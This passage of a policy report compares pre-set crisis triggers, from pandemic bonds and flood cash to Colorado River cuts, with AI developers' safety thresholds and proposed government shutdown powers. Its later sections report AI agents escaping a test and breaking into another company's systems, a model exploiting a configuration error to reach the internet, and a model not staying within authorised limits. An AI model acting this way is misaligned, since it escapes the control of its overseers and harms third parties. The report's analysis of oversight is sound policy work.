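| About 24 March 2020 | The 12 weeks end, counted from that report |
| 31 March | Cases first meet the growth condition |
| 17 April | The independent calculation agent reports that all conditions are met |
| 27 April | The steering body allocates $195.84 million to 64 countries |
| 30 September | The last of the money has reached the recipients |

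After the 12 weeks required by the rule, another five weeks passed before the steering body allocated the money, partly because the agent needed two weeks of data to confirm exponential growth.

The payout was also fairly small, averaging about $3 million per country. The insurance had two classes. The larger one, worth $275 million, mainly covered influenza, and a coronavirus outbreak could draw on only a sixth of it, or $45.8 million. The rest of the payout came from the smaller class, which paid its full $150 million.

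In its defence, the Bank pointed out that the poorest countries had reported only 4,653 cases, 0.62% of the world total, when the trigger was met. By this measure the money came early in their epidemics, but many of these countries were doing little testing, and by April every country was competing for the same protective equipment. The facility could not pay for preparations before the disease arrived, so a country with no cases received nothing. The Bank also noted that donors had paid $107.2 million in premiums for the $195.84 million payout. That was a good return, but only because a pandemic happened to begin within the three years of cover.

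Aid specialists harshly criticised the time it took to meet the requirements, as they had with Ebola, according to ProgramBusiness' *Pandemic Insurance for Poor Countries Pays Out $195.8 Million* (2020). The Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people, but the insurance paid nothing. In 2019 Michael Bennett, a World Bank official, told the journalist Karin Strohecker that the bonds covered cross-border events and required a set number of cases or deaths in more than one country. Uganda had only a few cases. This condition partly defeated the facility's purpose, because money to stop an outbreak from spreading abroad was available only after it had done serious harm there.

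The cash window did pay for the response to Ebola, with $11.4 million in 2018 and $50 million in 2019. It could transfer money within days of the steering body's approval (World Bank, 2019). In this case, discretion worked better than the automatic trigger. The insurance condition was too strict because it excluded the outbreak in Congo, the second-largest Ebola epidemic recorded up to then, even though the Bank intended the two windows to complement each other and the insurance did not have to cover every outbreak. The Bank did not renew the insurance when it matured in July 2020, and closed the whole facility in April 2021.

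### Cash before the flood in Bangladesh

A fund can act much sooner if its trigger is a forecast than if it waits for deaths, as donors did in Somalia in 2011. *Anticipatory action* means agreeing before a disaster which forecast will trigger a response, what the response will be and how much money it will get.

In July 2020 the UN tested this approach along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh. *The Importance of Being Early* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes a trigger with two stages. Preparations began if forecasts gave more than a 50% chance that the river's flow would stay for three days above a level reached about once in five years. The forecasts met this condition on 4 July, and the World Food Programme then started phoning people on existing lists of poor households to check their details. The second stage released the money once a five-day forecast put the water at least 0.85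 metres above the government's danger level. The forecast met this condition on 11 July.

Three days later the agency sent the first payments by mobile phone. Each household received 4,500 taka (about $53), enough for roughly two weeks of food. On average, the money arrived seven days before the flood peaked in the recipients' area. In 2019, cash from the same UN emergency fund had arrived 100 days after a severe flood peaked.

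The researchers could not randomly choose who received cash, so they compared recipients with households that missed out for an administrative reason. The agency had time to contract only one mobile payment company, bKash, so households on the same lists without a working bKash account got nothing. Pople and colleagues surveyed 6,803 households that had been sent cash and 2,235 that had not, about three months after the flood. They compared households within the same villages and controlled for characteristics such as education and family size.

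| Outcome | Without cash | With cash |
|---|---|---|
| Children ate at least three meals the day before | 80% | 84% |
| Life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Took any action to prepare for the flood | 53% | 59% |
| An adult went a whole day without food during the flood | 29% | 11% |

Recipients also lost fewer animals and other assets. The largest effect, on going without food, is less certain than the others because people reported it from memory five months after the flood, in a smaller survey. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response*, the original working paper by Pople, Dercon and colleagues (2021), put this reduction at 36%, compared with 62% in the final version. By the fifth month, the effects on children's meals and life satisfaction had disappeared because the other households had caught up, although adults who had received cash were eating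 better.

People with a working bKash account might differ from their neighbours in other ways. They were slightly better educated, and the researchers had no data on income or assets from before the flood. The results held for households with no schooling, though some became less precise. A bigger limitation is that the study compares early cash with no cash, so it can't show how much better early cash is than the same amount sent a week after the flood. A 2024 version of *The Importance of Being Early* reported that acting even one day earlier improved welfare, but the 2026 version treats this result as exploratory because it did not hold after a correction for testing many outcomes.

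The trigger worked well, but the payment system left out about two-fifths of the households it was meant to reach. The agency targeted 40,000 households, reached 38,000 by phone, and sent money to only 23,434.

Bangladesh's river forecasts are unusually accurate, so this success doesn't show that forecast triggers work everywhere. In 2016 a severe drought in Malawi left more than six million people needing food aid. The country had bought drought insurance from African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency, but the agency's computer model estimated that the drought had affected only about 20,000 people, so the trigger was not met. The model was based on a slow-maturing type of maize, but many farmers had switched to a faster one that needed rain at different times. The agency corrected the model and paid about $8 million in early 2017, many months after the failed harvest. The delay came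 from a faulty indicator rather than a refusal to act, as in the German states, and it took human judgement to notice and correct the error.

False alarms matter less for this kind of fund. If the river had stayed within its banks, the money would still have gone to very poor people, who mostly spend it on food. The main drawback is that the money is no longer available for the next flood. Under the cost-loss rule, such a fund can therefore act on a fairly low probability, whereas a government deciding on a curfew needs stronger evidence.

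### Shortage levels on the Colorado River

Of these crises, drought gives officials the most time to argue about the response. The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people in seven US states, as well as parts of Mexico. In 2007, after several dry years, the Department of the Interior, which runs the river's main dams, worked out with the states a set of cuts tied to the level of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam. Each August the department projected the lake's level for the following January. If the projected level was 1,075 feet above sea level or lower, the department would declare a shortage and reduce deliveries to Arizona and Nevada by 333,000 acre-feet a year. One acre-foot supplies one to three households for a year. The cuts rose to 417,000 acre-feet below 1,050 feet and 500,000 below 1,025. The states added more cuts in 2019.

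On 16 August 2021, Lake Mead was projected to be at about 1,066 feet at the start of 2022, and the US Interior Department declared the Colorado River's first shortage. Under the 2007 and 2019 agreements, Arizona lost 512,000 acre-feet in 2022, or 18% of its annual share, and Nevada lost 21,000. The states had settled the threshold and the cuts years before, so nobody had to persuade a governor that the drought had become an emergency.

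However, the cuts were too small. The 2007 rules cut the lower states' normal supply by only about 4% at the first shortage level and 7% at the last. The Department of the Interior's *Decision Framework for Colorado River Guidelines* (2026) says that measures over two decades "have not been sufficiently robust" to stop the reservoirs' decline. The yearly timetable was also slow. In August 2025 the department put Lake Mead in the mildest shortage category for all of 2026, but the following winter brought the lowest snowpack on record. In the spring the department had to act at its own discretion, holding back about 1.5 million acre-feet in Lake Powell, the large reservoir upstream of Lake Mead, and releasing more water from a reservoir further upstream. By August the combined storage of Lake Mead and Lake Powell was at its lowest since Lake Powell began filling in 1963.

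The 2007 rules expire at the end of 2026, and the states spent years failing to agree on new ones. KJZZ's *Arizona water agencies are in court over the Colorado River* (2026) reports that the lower states, Arizona, California and Nevada, offered voluntary cuts, while the upper states, Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming, offered none. The upper states argued that they already use less when less snow falls and must still send a fixed amount downstream. That obligation comes from a 1922 agreement based on too high an estimate of the river's flow, according to a Los Angeles Times commentary, *The Arizona-Nevada-California water war is heating up* (2026).

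On 21 August 2026 the Interior Department imposed its own two-year rules, the *Colorado River Guidelines for Coordinated Operations of Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), which cut deliveries to the lower states by a fixed 1.25 million acre-feet a year, or 17%. If Lake Mead seems likely to fall below 1,010 feet, the department must consult the states, but the rules set no further cut. Lake Powell has a stronger trigger, which requires the department to reduce releases, within limits, when the lake is projected to fall below 3,510 feet. Like a standing capital buffer, the fixed cut has the advantage that nobody has to recognise the crisis before it applies. But if the drought gets worse, the people who failed to agree before will have to negotiate again.

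Even the fixed cut is in dispute. Under a proposed deal, Arizona would give up 760,000 acre-feet, California 440,000 and Nevada 50,000. KJZZ's *This Colorado River plan would ease Arizona water cutbacks* (2026) reported on 17 November that the deal had stalled because California's cities and farms could not agree on how to divide the state's share. Southern California's main urban water supplier had offered to pay farm agencies to save water, but they had not accepted. Without a deal, the federal government decides how to divide the cuts. Nevada sued the Interior Department on 24 August. *Nevada sues Interior over cuts to 'already meager' Colorado River water allocation* (Heath, 2026) reports that the state could lose up to 213,556 of its 300,000 acre-feet. Arizona asked to join the case in October. *Federal government seeks more time to respond to Arizona's Colorado River lawsuit* (Klepp,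 2026) reports that the government had requested more time by 6 November.

The states probably found it easier to agree in 2007 because Lake Mead stood well above the first threshold and nobody knew when or whether the cuts would come. In 2026 they were negotiating over water that particular cities and farms would lose within months.

### Who could refuse, and who had already paid

| Trigger | What followed when the condition was met | Who could refuse | Money committed beforehand |
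|---|---|---|---|
| German agreement, March 2021 | States were supposed to tighten their rules | Every state government | No |
| German law, April 2021 | Restrictions applied two days later | No state or district | Not under the law itself |
| US reopening criteria, 2020 | A state was supposed to be ready to reopen | Every governor | No |
| World Bank insurance | Investors and insurers had to pay | Nobody, once the agent had confirmed the conditions | Yes |
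| Flood fund in Bangladesh | The World Food Programme sent cash | Nobody, after the second trigger | Yes |
| Colorado River rules of 2007 | The federal government cut deliveries | No state | None needed to make the cuts |

The German comparison is the best evidence that the power to refuse matters, because the threshold, the disease and the politicians were the same in March and April. State governments weakened the rule until they no longer could, and then applied it. The US criteria fit this pattern, but they were also so vague that some governors may have believed they were complying.

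Removing the power to refuse guarantees a response, but that response may still be late or too small. The World Bank's investors paid in full under a trigger that came too late, and the Colorado River states accepted cuts that were too small. In Bangladesh, the automatic trigger was not the only reason for success. The indicator gave several days' warning and the money was ready. Recipients also welcomed the action, so people had much less reason to obstruct it.

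Money committed in advance helps most when the response consists of spending, because it removes the need to ask donors for funds while a river is rising. It would have helped the German states less, where the main obstacle was public resistance to closures, although guaranteed payments to closed shops might have reduced that resistance.

The strong triggers were also hard to keep in place. Germany's law expired after ten weeks, the World Bank's investors were released when their contracts matured, and the Colorado River rules are ending without an agreed successor. An expiry date can make a strict trigger acceptable to people who would reject a permanent one. But the date should fall well after the period of greatest danger, and renewal negotiations should start while the indicator is still far from the threshold.

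## What AI developers did when their own thresholds came near

AI developers wrote their first safety triggers while the dangers still seemed distant. These triggers are usually *if-then commitments*, promises to take a stated safety measure if a model shows a stated capability. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank.

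In his main example, the dangerous capability is advising an amateur well enough that they could build and release a weapon of mass destruction. A developer whose model can do this must prevent users from getting such advice and terrorists from stealing the model's weights. If it can't do both, it should not release the model or even store it. In practice, that probably means pausing development once the capability seems near.

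People who disagree about how fast AI will advance can still agree on an if-then commitment. Those who expect dangerous models soon think it will lead to strong safeguards, while sceptics think it will require little more than regular testing. The commitment also helps a developer plan which safeguards to build and by when.

It is hard to tell whether a model has reached a *capability threshold*, the level at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. Ideally, researchers would give amateurs the model and some equipment and see whether they could make a weapon, but nobody can run that experiment. Developers mostly use easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on these is very unlikely to be able to help an amateur make a weapon, but one that does well might still be harmless, so the tests become less informative as models improve. Karnofsky suggested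 leaving a buffer by putting safeguards in place when the capability seems near.

### What happens at Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, contains four capability thresholds. For each one, it separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Two of the thresholds are:

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
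|---|---|---|
| A model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make catastrophic chemical or biological weapons | Keep filters that block dangerous requests, look for ways around them, and protect the weights | Make a strong argument that the model does not make individuals or small teams much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| AI can replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or dramatically speeds up AI progress | Complete ambitious security projects, monitor all critical development work, test the models' behaviour, and publish the findings | Make a strong argument that neither state-backed users, malicious employees nor the AI itself is likely to cause a catastrophe |

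The other two thresholds concern help with new kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed with development or release. If their case relies heavily on the risks that rivals' models would pose anyway, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. Outside experts must review the assessment if a model crosses the automated research threshold and the public version of the assessment leaves out important information. The reviewers can publish criticism, but the policy does not let them block a decision.

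The policy has most parts of a usable trigger, but the company bound by it also decides whether the condition has been met. Phrases such as "significantly help" leave a lot of room for judgement. Even the automated research threshold, which contains a number, is hard to apply. One way to cross it is for AI progress to double in speed. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the speed would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic would have to compare the new pace with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much to research. The threshold also requires that automation plausibly caused much of the change and that progress is likely to accelerate further.

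This definition became important in late 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, says METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers thought help from AI explained much of the increase. The estimate is close to the threshold's wording but doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed it, because the policy refers to AI capabilities as a whole and uses a different baseline.

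Anthropic had revised the definition in April and again in July. The July version clarified that the threshold is not met if AI merely offsets a slowdown in other sources of progress. Anthropic wanted to identify the start of runaway acceleration, which is a sensible aim. But when a company keeps rewriting a rule that binds it, outsiders find it hard to tell whether the new definition is better or just more convenient. In October 2024 Anthropic had also changed a threshold for models that could copy themselves and operate independently. Reaching it now led to more testing and faster preparation, but no longer triggered stronger safeguards automatically, because Anthropic had concluded that the capability did not justify them at the level first chosen.

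### Safeguards under doubt

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3, designed for models that could help amateurs make biological weapons. The company had not established that the model had this ability, but said it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models.

Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard for these safeguards so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the main biological threat came from large numbers of users getting around the model's restrictions, and that theft by a few employees would add little to it. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made the change just before the standard first applied.

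OpenAI also acted before it had proof. Its Preparedness Framework rates dangerous capabilities as "High" or, above that, "Critical". In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks online, as High in biology, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice do severe harm. In February 2026 it took a similar precaution with the cyber capabilities of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* had explained that the company was planning as though each new model could reach High in that area.

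The safeguards took engineering work and sometimes blocked legitimate requests, but all three products still went on sale. Under the cost-loss rule, a response with such small drawbacks is worthwhile even if the danger is quite unlikely.

The decision about GPT-6 Astra was harder because it affected development as well as release. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for the unreleased model. A model is rated Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an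 agent. OpenAI acted much faster than the bank supervisors who spent months gathering evidence about Silicon Valley Bank.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published 25 days later, confirmed the Critical rating. In expert-led tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and built working attacks from them. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough for release. It planned to release Astra widely but limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first, then extend it to more people who defend computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

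In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests designed to get around its restrictions, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards would have to catch the remaining 8.5%. Developers usually report results for their own products, as OpenAI did here, and such results are weaker evidence than an independent test.

The consequences of a Critical rating also seem to have softened. Under the early framework, according to Karnofsky's 2024 summary, OpenAI could not develop a model further if it was still Critical after safeguards. By 2026, a Critical model required stronger safeguards during development and before release. The two rules may be compatible, because good safeguards could have lowered the rating under the old one. But many readers in 2024 would have expected a Critical rating to stop development, whereas Astra's led to a delay of several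 weeks and a restricted release.

In these cases, the "cannot rule out" standard resolved ambiguity in favour of action, because the developer added safeguards unless it could show that they were unnecessary. It did not lead to an indefinite halt. The phrase is vague, since it covers both a 1% chance and a 40% chance, and the developer chooses how confident it needs to be. It is also hard to know how often developers fail to notice that a model has crossed a threshold, because they announce precautionary ratings but have nothing to announce when they wrongly rule out a capability.

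### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" safeguards kept the risk acceptable. A rewrite on 24 February 2026 removed the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI call it the most significant update to the policy so far.

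Anthropic's reason was that the overall danger depends on all developers. If it stopped while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. This is a stronger excuse than most governments have for delay. A country that stockpiles masks protects its own people even if its neighbours do nothing, but one developer's pause doesn't remove the risk from its rivals' models. But Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

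The new policy still promises a delay in two situations. First, if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it would wait until it could make a strong argument for safety or no longer had a significant lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it would match those measures. Neither promise applies in a close race against careless rivals, which is probably when a binding rule would be most useful. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, but that leaves the decision to its discretion.

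Critics objected that Anthropic had presented the old pledge as binding. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong forum post defending the rewrite, concedes that people could easily have thought Anthropic had bound itself to pause unilaterally, and that the company was responsible for this impression. One critic replied that Anthropic employees had told him explicitly, more than a dozen times, that the company had made this commitment. Even if the new policy is wiser, the critic has a point, because others can't rely much on a promise that its maker can withdraw when circumstances change.

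Anthropic's process for changing its Responsible Scaling Policy makes it easier to revise a threshold as it comes near. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust has no veto, unlike the upper house of Germany's parliament, which helped protect the Bundesbank's independence.

Anthropic has replaced its old pledge with regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than hard commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met one goal almost three months early. That goal was to find ways around its own biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bounty programme combined. Such goals can push a company to do difficult work on time, but Anthropic sets them, judges whether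 it has met them, and isn't obliged to stop anything if it misses one.

OpenAI's framework has had a similar escape clause since April 2025. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, provided it says so publicly and judges that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. When OpenAI announced Astra's release, it based its case on the strength of its safeguards and did not cite this clause. But if every developer has such a clause, a single careless company could allow all the others to relax their requirements.

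### The pauses of 2026

Developers stopped some work in 2026, but mostly after something had gone wrong. In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Several of the pauses that followed affected reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks.

| Start or announcement | What stopped | What came first | Outcome |
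|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's use of frontier models in research systems where they could run code or reach the internet | Incident | OpenAI restored the work in stages |
| 7 August | OpenAI's internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules | Written threshold | Much of it was still on hold on 18 August |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Incident, with the threshold as a second reason | The pause lasted two weeks |
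| Announced 18 August | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Incident, with the threshold as a second reason | The run restarted on 28 August |
| 20 September | OpenAI's training and evaluation of its most capable models | Incident | Training resumed on 1 October |
| Reported 28 September | The release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in safety tests | OpenAI was still holding it back on 18 November |

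The August pauses are the hardest to classify. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributed the slowdown to both the Hugging Face breach and the evidence about Astra. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) linked it to the breach, and OpenAI later described the two-week pause as following the breach. The pause of 7 August is therefore the only one in the table that clearly began with a written capability threshold.

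One likely reason is that capability thresholds concern what a model can do, whereas the incidents revealed weaknesses in how OpenAI contained and monitored its models. The company admitted that it had not monitored all training runs in which models used tools, and that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework. An incident is also a definite event, like the famine declaration in Somalia, and is much harder to dispute than a test result.

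OpenAI's decision to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra is more encouraging because the company acted on test results before the public had used the model. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. A capability threshold might not detect this kind of behavioural fault.

OpenAI reported that these measures caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The company did not publish figures that would let outsiders calculate how much the pauses had delayed it.

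### What happened after September

The September pause began when a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It ended after 11 days, but OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, about three weeks later. The restart followed a security overhaul, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

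During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account that the agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and said it had found no route that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. This suggests the pause produced useful repairs, but it doesn't show they were complete. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reported that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several further vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. They announced the findings on 22 October, three weeks after training had resumed.

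OpenAI also began turning these lessons into rules. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, said that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. By 18 November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and another before public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company also barred frontier models from the live internet during training. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, the Chinese technology site IT之家's summary of the November post, describes a new control system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

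A safety review before each stage is a better trigger than the next incident, because work can't proceed until someone approves it. But OpenAI still decides whether to approve it. Its internal safety advisers "may" review the conclusions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

On 30 November Anthropic announced that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and the model's behaviour. Neither an incident nor a capability threshold prompted the delay. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that Amodei could extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reported that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional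 employees to safety work. Scripps News, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models and would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research its successors.

Amodei called six weeks substantial because the top US developers are usually within a few months of each other, and their lead over Chinese rivals seldom exceeds six to 12 months. The delay would use up about 12% to 23% of that lead. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, which suggests that slowing down need not alarm shareholders, though one day's trading is weak evidence, particularly for a company that had joined the stock market less than two weeks earlier.

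In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes, but not always, does the right thing despite the near-term cost. Public pressure may also have influenced Anthropic's decision to delay the release of its next model. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the delay came amid mounting criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been close allies.

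Developers have therefore accepted delays of days or weeks, even when these were expensive. None has yet shown that it would stop for as long as necessary while a rival overtook it, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to do so before that situation arose. In his November essay, Amodei called for a law to block the training or release of models that cross certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such a law would hold every developer to a rule much like the one Anthropic had dropped in February.

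## Proposed triggers for government action on AI

A law like the one Amodei called for would let a government decide whether a developer must stop. By early December 2026, California's governor, several members of Congress and Anthropic had proposed such powers, but neither California nor Congress had enacted any.

These proposals can be compared on the six parts of a usable trigger: indicator, threshold, certifier, action, time limit and exit. Most are fairly clear about who would act and what they could order, but much less clear about how strong the evidence of danger must be.

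### California's shutdown order

In November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report by a state agency that had consulted California's emergency office and four outside experts. Its most important recommendation is to give officials the power to halt a dangerous model. According to *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, a UA.News article relaying the Anadolu news agency, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans will lose control. The developer would have to comply immediately, even if it challenged the order in court and asked for an injunction.

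The proposal would also require officials to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and to lift the order once the imminent danger has passed. After each order, the emergency office would investigate and update its safety guidance.

The state would act only as a fallback. CalMatters reports that the shutdown power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system that has gone wrong, and Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* adds cases where they cannot. This protects a developer that is handling the problem well. But officials would have to judge when a developer that is still trying has failed, and a company could repeatedly ask for more time.

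California would also require faster reporting. Under its existing law, SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if it presents an imminent threat, according to a California Assembly analysis. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) reports that the new limit would be 48 hours for most incidents and stay at 24 hours for imminent catastrophic risks.

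The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes a power to cap *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Computing power is much easier to measure than danger, so a cap on it could become the most precise trigger in the package if the state sets a specific limit.

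The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts on them. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them on incident reporting and "real shutdown authority".

### The bills in Congress

The SAFE AI Act would create a similar power at the federal level. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, a draft text on 2 December. In her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs describes an emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The announcement promises due process but does not specify what would end a halt.

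*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as the bill became law. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. But most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months. Until then, the secretary might have the power to stop a model but not yet have the evaluators who are supposed to supply the evidence.

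The bill would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, require developers to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on what goes into developing them. Such limits could lead to measurable triggers, but someone would still have to choose what to measure.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so the government would not have to recognise an emergency to stop a new release. If officials did nothing, the release would stay blocked, so inaction bias would favour caution. That bias could also hold back useful models for no good reason, and requiring approval before release does not by itself protect anyone from a model that escapes during internal testing. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also let the government block dangerous models, but without binding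 federal safety standards.

A narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give shutdown powers to the Department of Homeland Security. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes two tests for whether a system is covered. Its training must have used more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices, and a company offering it to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies would report incidents within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of $20 million a day, compared with a $10,000 fine under the Defense Production Act.

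Anthropic has offered Congress a draft of its own. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that, under the draft, the government could block a model only if a disaster were foreseeable, imminent and large enough to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause at least $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Outside evaluators would report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment, and the department would ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. The draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model.

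Amodei's essay of 30 November also suggested that developers might wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that safety experts thought his plan would not stop the most dangerous advances, and that some progressive lawmakers want to ban superintelligent AI. Like a standing capital buffer, the waiting period has the advantage of applying before anyone has detected a crisis. But it will help only if somebody uses the time to test the model and fix the problems they find.

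The bills may have a better chance in the next Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses. With 56 Senate seats, they would still need at least four Republican votes to reach the 60 usually required to end debate on a bill.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The Trump administration set up its Super Intelligence Force to decide how the federal government should handle advanced AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the group.

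At that first meeting, the group commissioned a report from the president's science advisers. The report will cover threats to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". According to a White House account, the members did not discuss new laws or rules.

Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build a system for AI companies to warn the government about breaches and other problems. The group's leaders have told companies that they will not tolerate "delayed notification", but that phrase does not specify how late a report must be to count as delayed. They later gave developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. The audits should make more information available, but a company can meet the deadline even if no one has decided which findings would justify stopping a model.

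### Red lines and escalation criteria

Other proposals focus on preparing governments for emergencies. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith, Katzke and Bullock, 2024) examines whether the US government could detect and respond to loss of control, cyberattacks and biological weapons. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) focuses on loss of control. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, November 2025) compares developers' safety policies with China's emergency system, which has four phases: prevention, warning, response and recovery. The paper suggests that tests for dangerous capabilities, with safeguards planned in advance, could supply the first two.

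Plans like these work better if governments have agreed on *red lines*, events that count as an emergency wherever they happen. WHO has a short list of this kind, which requires governments to report even a single case of smallpox, SARS or a new human influenza.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, apply the idea to AI. They developed eight criteria for sorting incidents into three groups: those that need international coordination, those that justify an alert, and those that need no international response. Three events lead to immediate escalation even if nobody has confirmed any harm:

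- a model helps someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- someone steals a model's weights;
- a developer loses control of its model.

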